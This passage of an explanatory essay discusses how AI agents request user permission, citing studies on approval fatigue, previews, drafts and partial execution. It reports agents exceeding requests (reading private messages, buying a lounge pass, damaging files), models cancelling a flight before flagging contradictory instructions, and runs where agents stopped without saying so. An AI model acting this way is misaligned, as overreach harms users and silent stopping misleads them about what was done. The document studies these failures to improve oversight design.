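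People who ask to see every decision may not scrutinise each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. The whole session averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

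Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about each action separately. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish the reason. The comparison also covers only the actions that the assistant had to ask about under people's rules.

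Smaller studies report similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

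Asking about Alex helps less when users answer out of habit. Suppose some users always choose the first name on the list, Alex Chen, and are right 60% of the time, while everyone else answers correctly. If the habitual users make up more than about 28% of all users, overall accuracy falls below the 89% break-even point and refusing becomes the better policy.

Answering "Alex Chen or Alex Kim?" requires more thought than clicking "Allow", and people seem to look harder at some requests than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted an error. None of these studies tests whether people start answering targeted questions out of habit too. An agent that asks only when the answer matters has a better chance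 of getting a considered reply than one that asks about every argument.

Agents should also be careful about what they learn from past replies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A user's bare refusal is also hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. Asking the user what was wrong would give the agent more specific information.

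### Previews

As a middle option between asking one question and refusing the whole action, an agent can preview the exact action before running it. The user can then catch a mistake in a part that the agent did not flag as uncertain. For the meeting, the preview might read: "Move 'Budget review' with Alex Chen to Friday 11 December at 15:00 and email him." A user who meant a different meeting could spot the error from the title or the name.

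*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that previews of changes are among the most informative ways to request approval, but products mainly use them for file edits. Most approval prompts show a single raw command.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 people, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent tries to send a file containing the individual invoices.

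| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding the exact arguments to the prompt prevented some bad approvals and added about seven seconds to each decision. More context prevented more of them, although the study was too small to show that the last version of the prompt is better than the third. Even with the best prompt, almost a quarter of the unsafe actions were approved. In many of the scenarios, the problem came from an earlier step, so the arguments alone couldn't reveal it. A wrong name in a meeting call should be easier to spot because it appears in the arguments.

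### Drafts and partial execution

A mistake does less harm if the action is reversible. The agent could move the meeting with `notify=false`, show the user the result, and send the email only after the user confirms it. If a wrong move then loses 0.5 points instead of 2, acting immediately is worth 0.31, which is better than refusing, but asking about the attendee first is worth 0.45. Acting is worth as much as asking only when a mistake loses about 0.1 points.

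A draft helps only if the user looks at it before it causes trouble. If the agent moves a meeting with Alex Chen and the user doesn't check the change, Chen may miss the meeting even though the change was easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help users decide which actions to check.

The agent can also carry out the steps that don't depend on the doubtful part. While it waits to learn which Alex the user means, it can search for both meetings and check when each person is free on Friday. If the request also asks for a summary of Thursday's sales, the agent can write that too. It has to wait for the user's answer before moving the meeting or sending any email about the move.

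If the agent has recorded where each value came from, it can tell which steps depend on the doubtful name and have to wait. But a step whose values are all reliable can still be unsafe to run alone. In AgentAbstain, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The cancellation needed no information from the new booking, but the user presumably wanted to cancel only if there was another flight to take.

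A step is safe to run early only if the user would still want it even if the rest never happens. The agent also has to tell the user what it has left undone. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs that called for holding back, the agent took no harmful action but neither said it had stopped nor asked for help, so a user could easily assume the task was finished.
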